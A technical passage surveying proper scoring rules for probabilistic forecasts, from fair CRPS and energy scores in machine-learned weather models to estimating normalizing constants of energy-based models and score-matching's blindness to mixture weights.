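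With two scenarios, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The forecaster can't simply place the scenarios far apart to score zero, because both must be drawn independently from the same distribution. If that distribution is too wide, both will often land far out on the same side of the outcome.

If every scenario except one equals the outcome, the fair score also does not penalize the last one, however far off it is, because the credit for spread exactly cancels its error. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore trains with an "almost fair" mixture of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS. In the example above, the mixture comes to 0.356.

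### Weather models trained on the CRPS

AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble model, uses random noise to generate different forecasts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) describes a version with a grid spacing of about a quarter of a degree, trained on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2017. Training begins with 300,000 parameter updates on six-hour forecasts. The model then learns to forecast further ahead by feeding its own output back in, first for two steps and later for up to 72 hours. The developers compute the almost fair CRPS at every grid point and average it over the globe. The model's ensemble forecasts match or beat those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

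FGN trains in much the same way, with two scenarios per example and the fair CRPS for each variable at each location. Its ensemble combines equal shares from four networks trained from different random starting points, to account for uncertainty about the model as well as the weather. A single network produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one specialized chip, eight times faster than GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier model. GenCast is a diffusion model, so it must run its network many times to remove noise at each forecast step.

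Alet and colleagues compared 56-member ensembles from the two models on the weather of 2023, which neither had seen in training. FGN had a lower CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by an average of 6.5%. For tropical cyclones, FGN's average predicted track three days ahead was about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead.

FGN's developers made the comparison themselves, and FGN is much larger, with about 180 million parameters per network against GenCast's 57 million. Size doesn't fully explain the result, though, because a single smaller FGN network, with no training on multi-step forecasts, still beat GenCast on nearly every measure.

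More surprisingly, FGN also improved on GenCast at forecasting how the weather in different places varies together. The training score is computed separately for each location, so a model could earn a perfect score while getting every regional average wrong. Alet and colleagues tested these joint forecasts by applying the CRPS to the average and the maximum over areas between 120 and 3,828 kilometers wide. FGN improved on GenCast by 8.7% for averages and 7.5% for maximums, more than it had for single locations. It also did 4.8% better on wind speed, which is calculated from its separate forecasts of the eastward and northward wind.

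The CRPS doesn't guarantee this. Alet and colleagues suspect that the network's design is responsible. The same 32 random numbers drive the forecast everywhere on Earth, so the network can't vary each location independently, and the easiest way to get every location right may be to learn how they vary together. The constraint may also be slightly too tight, since some fields show a faint honeycomb pattern. The score's propriety therefore explains only part of FGN's success, and a model with more freedom might score well while getting wrong what the score doesn't measure.

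### Scoring whole fields

The obvious remedy is to train on the full energy score, which treats the whole field as one outcome. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield tested this in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (July 2026). They trained three versions of AIFS-CRPS that differed only in their training score, using a grid of about one degree and weather from 1979 to 2020. They then compared eight-member ensembles on the weather of 2022.

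| Training score | What it compares | Skill outside the tropics | Skill in the tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost fair CRPS | each grid point separately | similar | middle |
| Global energy score | the whole field of one variable | similar | worst |
| Graph energy score | each point with its 16 nearest neighbors | similar | best |

The ranking in the tropics was the same under the CRPS, the global energy score and the graph energy score. Training on the global energy score didn't produce the best forecasts there, even as measured by that score. So the recent success of weather models doesn't depend on scoring each point separately, and a single distance over the whole globe seems to be a poor replacement.

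The graph energy score is not strictly proper by itself, because it compares distributions of local patches, and two forecasts can agree on every patch while differing in how distant regions vary together. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield therefore added the global energy score with a weight of 0.1, which makes the combined score strictly proper. Overlapping groups were enough for the discrete rules because those rules compare relative weights.

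Scoring values jointly made a visible difference on a smaller problem. In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) tested a model of that name at 122 weather stations in the French Alps. The model predicts 42 hours of temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation at once. They trained one version on the CRPS for each hour and another on the energy score of each 42-hour series. On forecasts for 2024, the two versions had almost the same CRPS, but training on whole series lowered the energy score, computed across the stations, by 0.6% to 3.8%, depending on the variable.

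The two versions differed more in graphs of individual forecasts than in these numbers. For precipitation at Zermatt, the version trained hour by hour produced smooth curves stacked one above another, which looked like the quantiles of a distribution and not like real rain. The other version's scenarios rose and fell more like real showers, although they still varied too little from hour to hour. Landry and colleagues suggest that models such as FGN avoid the problem because they predict one step at a time, which imposes a structure that STIPP lacks. They also doubt that straight-line distance would be sensitive to such faults with far more than 42 values.

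Developers can also use the energy score only for values that have to fit together. *Vernier* (Shah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refines US forecasts from a three-kilometer grid to a 100-meter one. The model is trained with the fair CRPS for temperature, dew point and wind speed, and with a fair energy score for the eastward and northward wind together. Its only training observations come from scattered weather stations, which works because both scores can be computed wherever a measurement exists. At stations excluded from training, the model had a lower CRPS in 2026 than every probabilistic baseline in the comparison.

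### Combining the CRPS with diffusion

FGN and AIFS-CRPS are fast because they produce a scenario in one pass, but they have to learn the full range of possible futures from the present weather alone. Park, Nam and colleagues, in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (September 2026), found that this becomes difficult over longer time steps. When they trained models to forecast three or five days ahead in a single step, the CRPS on new data improved at first and then got worse, while the CRPS on the training data kept improving.

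Their remedy borrows from diffusion models. During training, the network also sees a corrupted copy of the true future,

(1 − t) × future + t × noise,

with t drawn at random between 0 and 1, and has to predict the clean future. A small t makes the task easy. At t = 1 the hint is pure noise and the task is ordinary forecasting, which is how the finished model operates. The loss at every t is the fair CRPS. Denoising score matching rewards a forecast of noisy data, but this method always grades a forecast of the clean future, so honest forecasts remain optimal.

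The table gives the reduction in CRPS on the weather of 2020, for two network designs on a coarse grid with nine variables.

| Length of a single jump | FGN design | FourCastNet 3 design |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 3 days | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| 5 days | 7.0% | 6.9% |

The new method's large gains were for forecasts that jump three days ahead in one step, which a developer can avoid by taking six 12-hour steps instead. With the FGN design and ordinary training, the six steps gave a normalized CRPS of 0.142, better than the 0.169 that the new method achieved in one jump. Applying the new method to the 12-hour steps improved the three-day forecast by only 0.1%.

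Tests on a finer grid with 84 variables are more encouraging. Park and colleagues trained a model called MOSAIC from scratch both ways, and the new method gave a lower CRPS in 787 of 840 combinations of variable and lead time. Forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface improved by 3.5% one day ahead and 1.3% ten days ahead. The method also helped when forecasts started from operational data instead of the reconstructed weather used in training. Ordinary MOSAIC then beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 58% of comparisons, down from 99.5%, while the version with the new training still beat it in 87%. Park and colleagues offer no proof that the extra tasks should help.

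### What forecast centers check

Weather forecasting is a good test because the outcomes are known within days and anyone can observe them. Google publishes the operational forecasts from its version of GenCast, and ECMWF posts scorecards for new versions of its physics-based model. An outsider can therefore compare archived forecasts with later observations without access to the model.

The usual checks cover one variable at one place and time. They include the CRPS, the error of the ensemble average, and the ratio of the ensemble's spread to that error, which should be close to 1. Rank histograms show where the outcomes fall among the scenarios. Other checks are closer to users' needs. In its standard procedure for rain, Météo-France checks whether a six-hour total passed a threshold, and counts the event as forecast if the model put it within 50 kilometers of the station. FGN's developers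 also calculated how much money a user would save by preparing for extreme heat or wind whenever the forecast made it worthwhile.

Much less of this testing checks whether a scenario is believable as a whole. In *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*, Dodson and Dutta (2025) reviewed eight leading machine-learned weather models from a public benchmark. All eight papers reported the root-mean-square error of a single forecast or an ensemble average, but they shared no standard set of scores beyond that. Forecasters also commonly move the fields to a 1.5-degree grid (about 170 kilometers at the equator) before scoring them, which removes much of the fine detail in which competing models differ most.

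### Wrong dependence between variables

Critics of the energy score accept that it is strictly proper but object that it barely changes when a forecast gets the relationships between variables wrong. Pic, Dombry and colleagues trace this objection to Pinson and Tastu (2013) in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). Pinson and Tastu found that, for pairs of normally distributed variables, the score is more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the variance or the dependence between the variables. In 2015, Scheuerer and Hamill found the same insensitivity with more than two variables.

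Suppose the temperatures in two towns each have a standard deviation of 2°C, and their correlation is 0.8. One forecaster reports all of this correctly, while a second gives the correct distribution for each town but treats the two temperatures as independent. Both get the same CRPS at each town. Their expected energy scores are 1.69 and 1.74, a difference of 2.9%. A forecaster with the right correlation who was half a degree too warm in both towns would score about the same as the second. Yet the second forecaster puts the chance that both towns are colder than average at 25%, when it is 40%. Anyone planning for heating demand across both towns would care far more about that error than about half a degree.

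The problem grows with the number of variables. The squared distance between two scenarios is a sum with one term per variable. When there are many variables and most are only weakly related, this sum stays close to its average, which depends only on the forecasts for the separate variables. With 500 such pairs of towns, each pair unrelated to the others, ignoring the correlation within every pair raises the expected energy score by about 0.008%. The KL divergence, however, grows from 0.51 nats for one pair to 255 nats for 500. A judge with limited data could easily miss the difference with the energy score, but not with log loss, if log loss were available.

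Scheuerer and Hamill's answer was the variogram score, which looks only at differences between variables:

S(Q, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − avg |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The sum runs over pairs of variables, and the weights wᵢⱼ let the judge emphasize pairs that should be related, such as neighboring towns. With p = 2 and one pair of towns, the honest forecaster expects a squared temperature difference of 1.6 and the other forecaster expects 8. Lower scores are better, and the honest forecaster's expected variogram score is 5.1, about one-ninth of the other's 46.1.

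The variogram score can't detect a bias that is the same everywhere. A forecast that is 10°C too warm at every location gets the same score as the correct one, because the differences between locations are still right. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and a judge has to pair it with something that checks the values themselves. Pic and colleagues generalize this approach. A proper rule can score any summary of a scenario, such as a regional maximum or the difference between two towns, and adding several of these scores gives another proper rule. Each score in the sum measures a specific feature, so the judge can see which feature a forecaster got wrong.

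Multi-scale losses follow this recipe. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel illustrate the need for them with a forecast of sine waves whose starting point is random. At any fixed location, the distribution of values is the same whatever the wavelength, so the CRPS computed point by point is the same for short and long waves. Their loss scores smoothed versions of the forecast and the outcome, then scores what the smoothing removed. Smoothing nearly erases short waves but leaves long ones almost intact, so a forecast with the wrong wavelength scores worse. In simulations with three scales and eight scenarios per forecast, the correct wavelength got the lowest score.

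Training AIFS-CRPS with a loss computed at two scales didn't change its CRPS, but it removed some spurious small-scale variation from the forecast maps and made them look more like the real atmosphere. ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble now trains with this kind of loss.

The July 2026 comparison tested twelve training scores on smaller models. It measured how much each forecast field varied at different wavelengths, averaged over 84 starting dates in 2022. The global energy score controlled small-scale variation poorly, with no advantage over the plain CRPS. Every loss that separated the scales controlled it better. Once each scale had a suitable weight, the remaining differences between methods were small. How much weight a developer gives to fine detail seems to matter more than which multivariate rule they choose, at least for small models with short training.

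Dependence over time needs similar care. Dodson and Dutta apply a kernel score to the whole sequence of weather at a location. Their kernel compares two paths using a long list of integrals computed from each. The simplest integrals measure each variable's total change, and the next ones capture the order in which variables moved, such as whether pressure fell before the wind rose. They prove that the score is strictly proper when each path includes the time and a fixed starting point. As with the energy score, the true distribution therefore scores best on average, but a year of forecasts may not be enough to reveal a given error.

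### Energy-based models need a sampler

FGN and AIFS-CRPS produce scenarios directly. An energy-based model produces only an energy for each outcome someone proposes, so the judge needs an algorithm to turn energies into scenarios. A standard choice is Langevin dynamics, which starts somewhere and repeats the step

new y = y − s∇E(y) + √(2s) × random noise,

with a small step size s. The gradient pulls the sample toward low energy and the noise keeps it moving, and Z never appears. If the steps are small and the process runs long enough, the samples follow the model's distribution.

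A sampler may need to run for a very long time. The time it takes to cross a ridge between two low-energy valleys grows roughly as e^h, where h is the height of the ridge. For a height of 20, e^h is nearly 500 million. A sampler that rarely crosses between valleys mixes badly, and its scenarios mostly reflect where it started.

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be very close to −5 or 5. One model has the correct energy function, while another gives an outcome near 5 a 90% chance. The table shows each model's expected energy score with β = 1.

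| Energy function | Where the scenarios come from | Expected energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | a sampler that mixes well | 2.5 |
| Correct | a sampler stuck at −5 | 5.0 |
| Wrong, 90% at 5 | a sampler that mixes well | 4.1 |
| Wrong, 90% at 5 | stuck samplers, half started in each valley | 2.5 |

The perfect model gets the worst score in the table, and the wrong model ties for the best. A developer could get the result in the last row without intending to deceive anyone, by starting the samplers from past observations that are split evenly between the two valleys. The energy score is still proper here, but it evaluates the sampler's output rather than the model itself.

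A milder problem affects samplers that do explore properly. Successive states of one run resemble each other, but the fair estimate requires independent scenarios. If scenarios from a bell curve have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the average distance between them is half what it should be. The forecaster then gets too little credit for spread, and an honest forecaster's expected CRPS comes out 50% too high. Using a separate long run for each scenario avoids this but takes more computation.

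A judge can make the test fair by fixing the sampler, its starting points and the number of steps in advance, and by scoring the model and sampler together as one forecaster. This is reasonable when users will see only the scenarios. It is less useful when a planning program compares energies directly to choose among actions, because a good score for the scenarios doesn't show that those energies are right. The weather results don't show this either, because the models that did so well have no energy function that their samples could fail to match.

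## The case for estimating the normalizing constant

The Hyvärinen score, its discrete relatives and the energy score avoid Z by giving up log loss. The alternative is to keep log loss and estimate Z. Log loss is E(y) + log Z, and log Z is the same for every outcome, so one good estimate is enough to score a model on a whole test set. Keeping log loss would also restore its limit on the error in any event's probability. But any error in the estimate of log Z changes the score by the same amount, so if a judge's estimate is 3 nats too low, the model's log loss looks 3 nats better than it is.

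### Importance sampling

A judge can rewrite the integral for Z as an average. This takes a proposal, meaning a distribution that is easy to sample from and has a known density r(y). Then

Z = ∫ exp(−E(y)) dy = ∫ r(y) · [exp(−E(y))/r(y)] dy,

so Z is the average of exp(−E(y))/r(y) over samples from the proposal. In the earlier weather example, rain has a weight of 1 and dry weather 0.368. With a fair coin as the proposal, the two ratios are 2 and 0.736, which average to 1.368, the correct Z.

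The expected value is exactly Z as long as the proposal can produce every outcome the model gives weight to. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate depends on how closely the proposal matches the model. Suppose the model is a bell curve and the proposal is a bell curve 1.5 times as wide. With one variable, 20 samples give Z to within about 10%. With 100 independent variables and the same mismatch in each, the same accuracy takes about 10 billion samples, because the mismatches multiply and a few rare samples account for nearly all of the total.

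Annealed importance sampling, which Neal introduced in 2001, divides the mismatch into small steps by using a chain of distributions that change gradually from the proposal into the model. Each run starts with a sample from the proposal and a weight of 1. At every step, the judge multiplies the weight by the ratio of the next distribution's unnormalized density to the current one's, evaluated at the sample. The judge then moves the sample with a few updates from a sampler suited to the next distribution. The expected final weight is again exactly Z, even if the sampler moves too slowly to match each distribution. In the example with 100 variables, ten well-chosen steps reduce the number needed from 10 billion samples to about 2,000 runs, provided the sampler mixes fully at each step. A sampler that gets stuck in one low-energy region loses much of this advantage.

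A designer can also build the model around a good proposal. Dai and Du describe residual energy-based models, which multiply a normalized base density by exp(−correction). Z is then the mean of exp(−correction) under the base, which is easy to estimate from samples if the corrections are small. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* applies this to an autoregressive language model. On two large datasets, the combined model had a lower estimated perplexity than several purely autoregressive models.

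### Why the error flatters the model

An unbiased estimate of Z gives an estimate of log Z that is too low on average, which makes the model's log loss look better than it is. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be half of Z or one and a half times Z. It averages to Z, but its logarithm averages to log Z − 0.14, because the logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equally large overestimate. This bias follows from Jensen's inequality and affects both kinds of importance sampling. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on such an estimate maximizes an upper bound on the likelihood, and that this bound may be very loose.

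For an accurate estimate, the bias is about half the relative variance, so a typical error of 10% in Z lowers the estimate of log Z by only 0.005 on average. The bias is much larger when the proposal rarely samples the regions where the model puts most of its weight. Suppose 99% of the weight lies in a region that the proposal reaches once in 1,000 samples. A judge who draws 100 samples misses the region nine times out of ten. The judge then estimates Z at about 1% of its true value and reports a log loss 4.6 nats too low, and cannot detect the error from those samples.

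A forecaster who knows the proposal can exploit this by raising the weights in a region where real outcomes fall but the judge's samples do not. This lowers E(y) without raising the estimate of Z, so the trick of multiplying the weights by 1,000 works again.

### Bounding the loss from both sides

Since importance sampling gives a log loss that is too low on average, a judge also needs an estimate that errs in the other direction. Senetaire and colleagues get one from the tangent to the logarithm. For any number b,

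log Z ≤ b + Z e^(−b) − 1,

with equality only when b = log Z. The log loss is therefore at most E(y) + b + Z e^(−b) − 1. This expression contains Z itself and not its logarithm, so an unbiased estimate of Z gives an unbiased estimate of the upper bound.

The developer can learn b, a guess at log Z, along with the energy. A guess that is off by 0.1 raises the bound by only 0.005 nats. A guess 3 nats too high raises it by 2 nats, and one 3 nats too low raises it by 16. If a forecaster submits b with the energy and the judge uses the bound as the penalty, the forecaster gets the best expected score by submitting the true distribution with b = log Z. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 without changing b from that value lowers the energy term by 6.9 nats but raises the penalty by 999.

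Senetaire and colleagues used this bound to train energy-based models on three standard datasets and compared them with published results for eight normalized models. The table gives their likelihoods as losses.

| Data | Variables | Log loss of the energy-based model | Normalized models that did better | Worse | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 6 | −0.41 to −0.28 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
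| Gas sensors | 8 | −7.74 to −5.73 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Particle collisions | 21 | 19.20 to 19.22 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The interval for the gas sensors is 2 nats wide, but no competitor falls inside it, so every comparison is settled. The interval for electricity use leaves two comparisons open even though it is only 0.13 nats wide. Someone who had only the optimistic end of that interval, −0.41, would have ranked the energy-based model ahead of all eight competitors.

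These bounds hold on average but can fail in a single run. If both bounds use samples that missed the region with 99% of the weight, and the developer fitted b to similar samples, the interval will look accurate because it is narrow, but both ends will be about 4.6 nats too low.

By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate of a positive number exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so a judge can subtract ln 20, or 3 nats, from the estimated log Z and be 95% confident that the true value is at least that high. This doesn't guarantee that the estimate isn't far too low. That guarantee requires exact samples from the model. The average of r(y)/exp(−E(y)) over such samples is 1/Z, provided the model gives weight to everything the proposal can produce, and by Jensen's inequality the resulting estimate of log Z is too high on average. In the example, 99% of these samples would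 fall in the region that the proposal missed, but drawing them requires a sampler that mixes well.

A reported interval is still much easier to check than a single number. Anyone with the energy function can try a different proposal distribution, and if repeated runs give a larger total weight, the reported loss was too low.

### Noise contrastive estimation

Importance sampling estimates Z for one energy function at a time, but training changes the energy function at every update. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) instead treat −log Z as one more parameter, c, and learn it with the others. Maximum likelihood can't learn c this way because it would increase c without limit.

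The method mixes real outcomes with artificial ones, drawing ν noise points from a known density n(y) for every real outcome. It then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If e^c exp(−E(y)) were the true density of the real outcomes, Bayes' rule would give the log-odds that a point y is real as

c − E(y) − log n(y) − log ν.

The classifier uses this formula, and training adjusts the energy and c to minimize its log loss in classifying points as real or noise. Raising c increases the probability the classifier assigns to every point being real, which increases its loss on the noise points. After training, c is the estimate of −log Z.

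Suppose we take 1,000 days from the weather example, 731 rainy and 269 dry, and add 1,000 tosses of a fair coin as noise, 500 for each kind of weather. Of the 1,231 rainy points, 731 are real, so the odds that a rainy point is real are 731/500 = 1.462. The classifier's odds for rain are e^c × 1/0.5, which equal 1.462 when e^c = 0.731. That gives Z = 1/0.731 = 1.368, as before, and the dry points give the same value.

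Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that noise contrastive estimates converge to the truth if the model family contains the true distribution, the noise can fall anywhere the data can, and some technical conditions hold. More noise points improve accuracy. For a normalized model and noise that follows the same distribution as the data, one noise point per real outcome gives twice the variance of maximum likelihood, and ten give 1.1 times. The method also avoids a weakness of importance sampling, in which one rare sample can dominate, because *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) shows that it multiplies each point's contribution to the gradient by a factor that is always below one.

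*Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026) goes further and gives Z its own prior. This produces a posterior distribution for Z, which shows how uncertain its value is.

A constant c learned this way is only guaranteed to normalize the model if the model is correct. Suppose it really rains on half of all days, but the model still has weights of 1 and 0.368. With a fair coin as noise, the best classifier has e^c = 0.824. The model then gives rain 82% and dry weather 30%, a total of about 113%, so its log loss is 0.12 nats too low. The judge can avoid this by contrasting the noise with samples from the model instead of real outcomes. The energy is then correct by definition, and only Z is unknown. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) treats this special case separately.

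### When noise and data barely overlap

The classifier learns little if the noise looks nothing like the data. Suppose its log-odds are about 20 for every real outcome and −20 for every noise point. Raising c by 5 changes its average loss by less than a millionth of a nat, so no realistic sample could reveal an error of 5 nats in log Z. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this the density-chasm problem and reports that it appeared whenever the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats. Photographs and white noise are much further apart. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that a classifier can separate them almost perfectly without learning anything meaningful about images.

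The remedy, which resembles annealing, is to turn the data into noise gradually and train a classifier on each pair of neighboring datasets in the resulting chain. Each classifier has a hard enough task to learn from, and its log-odds estimate the log ratio of the two neighboring densities. The sum of these log-odds estimates the log ratio of the data density to the noise density. The intermediate densities can be unknown because the method only needs samples from them. However, *Classification Diffusion Models* finds that this approach still fails on data more complicated than handwritten digits.

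### The diffusive classification loss

A method from January 2026 trains one network for the whole chain. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, give the network an energy E_t(y) and an adjustable constant F_t for every noise level t. Training picks N levels at random, adds the corresponding amounts of noise to real data, and asks which level each noisy sample came from. The network's probability for level i is

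exp(F_i − E_i(y)) / Σ_j exp(F_j − E_j(y)),

and the penalty is log loss on that answer. Each noise level therefore serves as the contrasting noise for the others.

The full training loss adds denoising score matching because the classification task alone doesn't determine the densities. Multiplying the densities at every noise level by the same function of y leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged. Score matching detects this change because it alters the slopes. The classification task is still needed because it detects wrong weights on separate groups of outcomes, which score matching can miss. OuYang and colleagues prove that the true densities are the only minimizer of the combined loss. This loss takes N + 1 network evaluations per noise level, and score matching alone takes two, so with N = 2 the combined loss adds one evaluation.

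OuYang and colleagues state that the learned F_t is not the true −log Z. Adding 5 to every F_t changes neither part of the loss, so training determines only the differences between noise levels. But at the highest noise level of a diffusion model, the data is almost entirely gone and the density is close to a known bell curve. A judge could set the constant there and use the learned differences to find the constant for clean data.

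The first tests used mixtures of 40 Gaussians, whose exact densities are known. The table compares the combined loss with denoising score matching alone, with the same amount of computation for each. Sample error is the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between generated and true samples, multiplied by 100.

| Variables | Classification loss, combined | Classification loss, score matching alone | Sample error, combined | Sample error, score matching alone |
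|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.41 | 9.19 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 4.04 | 85.07 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 128 | 4.40 | 383.53 | 3.54 | 1.99 |

The improvement in classification loss is unsurprising, since only the combined method trained on it. With 128 variables, its samples also got somewhat worse. A comparison with the exact log densities is stronger evidence. On a path between a mixture of two bell curves and a mixture of 40, again with 128 variables, only the combined method closely matched the exact values at every stage.

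A chemistry experiment tests the estimate of Z even more directly. A free energy is −log Z multiplied by a temperature factor, so a difference in free energy measures the ratio of two normalizing constants. For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, the reference difference between solvent and vacuum is 29.43. An existing method estimated it at 27.30 ± 0.45, and adding the classification loss changed the estimate to 29.02 ± 0.41. On other molecular systems, the new loss performed about as well as a rival technique and trained 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. OuYang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and leave images and text to future work.

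### A different constant for every context

A world model's normalizing constant Z(x) depends on the context x, which includes the action, so it matters when choosing between actions. Suppose the harmful outcomes have a total unnormalized weight of 1 under each of two actions, but Z is 10 for the first action and 1,000 for the second. The chance of harm is then 10% for the first and 0.1% for the second.

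A judge who tests the model in 10,000 situations has to estimate 10,000 constants. Random errors mostly cancel in the average, but the bias in the estimates of log Z does not. If each estimate of Z(x) has a relative variance of 0.2, the average log loss is about 0.1 nats too low. The loss is understated more for a model whose constants are harder to estimate, which can reverse a ranking.

The upper bound helps here because its errors do average out. The developer replaces the single guess b with a function b(x), usually a neural network, and the penalty becomes

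E(x, y) + b(x) + Z(x) e^(−b(x)) − 1.

The judge can replace Z(x) with an unbiased estimate from a few samples, or even one. Each penalty is then noisy, but the average over many situations approaches the true value of the bound. The forecaster has to supply b(x) and is penalized if it is inaccurate. The average can still be misleading if the proposal distribution rarely samples the regions where the model puts most of its weight, because the correction then depends on a few very large penalties that may never occur in the test.

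Sander, Roulet and colleagues (2025) develop this approach in *Joint Learning of Energy-based Models and their Partition Function* for predicting sets of labels and rankings, where even 20 items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. They prove that minimizing the average penalty over all continuous functions gives the exact maximum likelihood solution, with b(x) = log Z(x) for every x. A real network only approximates this, but in their experiments it also estimated log Z(x) well for inputs it had not seen in training. That is encouraging for world models, but a system that acts in the world will sometimes meet situations very unlike its training data, where b(x) is only a guess.

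Senetaire and colleagues tested a learned b(x) on four tasks of predicting a quantity from an image. For counting cells, with samples from a fixed bell curve, training on the bound gave a log loss between 2.70 and 2.73, while noise contrastive estimation gave one between 3.37 and 9.68. For five of their eight noise contrastive estimation results, they list no upper limit and mark the model as unnormalized.

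Some developers train models without estimating the constants. Ranking noise contrastive estimation trains the model to pick out one real outcome from among K noise samples, and Z(x) cancels because all the candidates share the same context. Dai and Du consider this method especially convenient for models with a context, but it leaves Z(x) to be estimated separately. Other developers fix every constant at 1 and rely on the network to learn to normalize its own outputs. This has worked for some flexible language models, but *Dealing with a large number of classes* (2016) found that it performed very poorly in softmax regression, a much simpler classifier.

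*Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the ranking method to learn how a situation s and an action a lead to the next situation. Dai and Du explain that such a world model can guide actions without Z(s, a), because each action's long-run value is a weighted sum of features the model has learned. Z(s, a) is approximately a weighted sum of closely related features, with the same weights for every situation and action. A developer who wanted probabilities from the model could therefore estimate this one set of weights instead of a separate constant for each context.

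## Do the scores notice wrong weights on separate scenarios?

A world model may perfectly describe what happens if the car ahead brakes and what happens if it drives on, but still get the probability of braking wrong. Each such group of similar outcomes is a scenario, and its weight is its probability. Two scenarios are separate if outcomes between them almost never happen. Log loss, the energy score and the Hyvärinen score all give the true weights the best expected score, but the penalty for wrong weights can be large under one score and almost zero under another.

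### One error under three scores

Suppose the true distribution combines two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve centered at −5 has 80% of the probability, and the one centered at 5 has 20%. A forecaster gets both curves right but gives each 50%.

The curves barely overlap, so the KL divergence is that of a yes-or-no question about which curve the outcome came from:

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats.

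The energy score's divergence, with β = 1, integrates the squared gap between the true and forecast cumulative probabilities. That gap is 0.3 between the two curves. Their centers are 10 apart, but their width reduces the effective distance to 8.87, so the divergence is 0.3² × 8.87 = 0.80.

For the Fisher divergence, write r(y) for the probability that an outcome at y came from the right-hand curve. The slope of the log density is −y − 5 + 10r(y). Under the truth, r(y) is 1/(1 + 4e^(−10y)), and under the forecast it is 1/(1 + e^(−10y)). The Fisher divergence is therefore

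50 ∫ p(y) (r_true(y) − r_forecast(y))² dy.

The two versions of r differ by as much as a third near y = 0, but they are almost identical near −5 and 5, where the outcomes are. The true density at zero is only 0.0000015, so the integral comes to 0.0000023.

Now suppose the right-hand scenario has a true probability of 1% and the forecaster gives it 0.01%. The table shows the divergences for both errors.

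| True weights | Forecast weights | KL divergence | Energy-score divergence | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% | 0.193 | 0.80 | 0.0000023 |
| 99% and 1% | 99.99% and 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.00087 | under 0.00001 |

These divergences have different units, so a fairer comparison is how much data a judge needs to detect the wrong weights. Suppose the judge wants the forecaster's average score to be three standard errors worse than a correct forecast's. For the 50–50 forecast, this takes about 75 outcomes under log loss, 65 under the energy score and 50 million under the Hyvärinen score. The Hyvärinen figure is so large because only outcomes close to zero separate the two forecasts under that score, and about three outcomes in a million fall within 0.5 of zero.

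The energy score barely penalizes the error on the rare scenario, because it squares the error of 0.0099. A forecaster with the right weights who placed everything 0.06 too far to one side would lose just as much. If the forecast probability falls further, to one in a million, the KL divergence more than doubles to 0.082, while the energy score's divergence rises by only 2%. The error is still detectable, since the score also varies less from one outcome to the next. A judge needs about 5,000 outcomes to detect it under the energy score and 1,450 under log loss. But the energy score gives a forecaster little reason to improve the rare scenario if they could remove a slight bias instead.

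As the scenarios move farther apart, the KL divergence stays the same, the energy score's divergence grows in proportion to the distance, and the Fisher divergence shrinks rapidly toward zero. For the 50–50 forecast, the Fisher divergence is 0.004 with the curves at −3 and 3, and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with the curves at −7 and 7.

### Why the weights drop out of the gradient

*Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) explains the cause. The log-density gradient of a mixture at y is an average of the scenarios' gradients, each weighted by the probability that y came from that scenario. If the scenarios are well separated, this probability is almost exactly 0 or 1 at nearly every outcome that occurs, so the mixture's gradient there is almost exactly that of one scenario, whatever that scenario's weight. In the example, the weights affect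 only where the slope switches from one curve's to the other's, which is y = 0.14 for the truth and y = 0 for the forecast.

The gradient does determine the weights in principle, because adding up the slope along a path from one peak to the other gives the difference in log density between them. Here the forecast's slope is wrong by up to 3.3 over a few tenths of a unit, which is enough to change the ratio of the weights by a factor of four, but almost no data fall in that stretch of the path.

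A model can even include a scenario that never occurs and receive almost no penalty. In one of Wenliang and Kanagawa's examples, all the data come from a single bell curve. The model gives that curve 0.1% of its weight and puts the other 99.9% on a distant curve where no data fall. The Fisher divergence is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, while log loss would penalize this model by about 6.9 nats per outcome.

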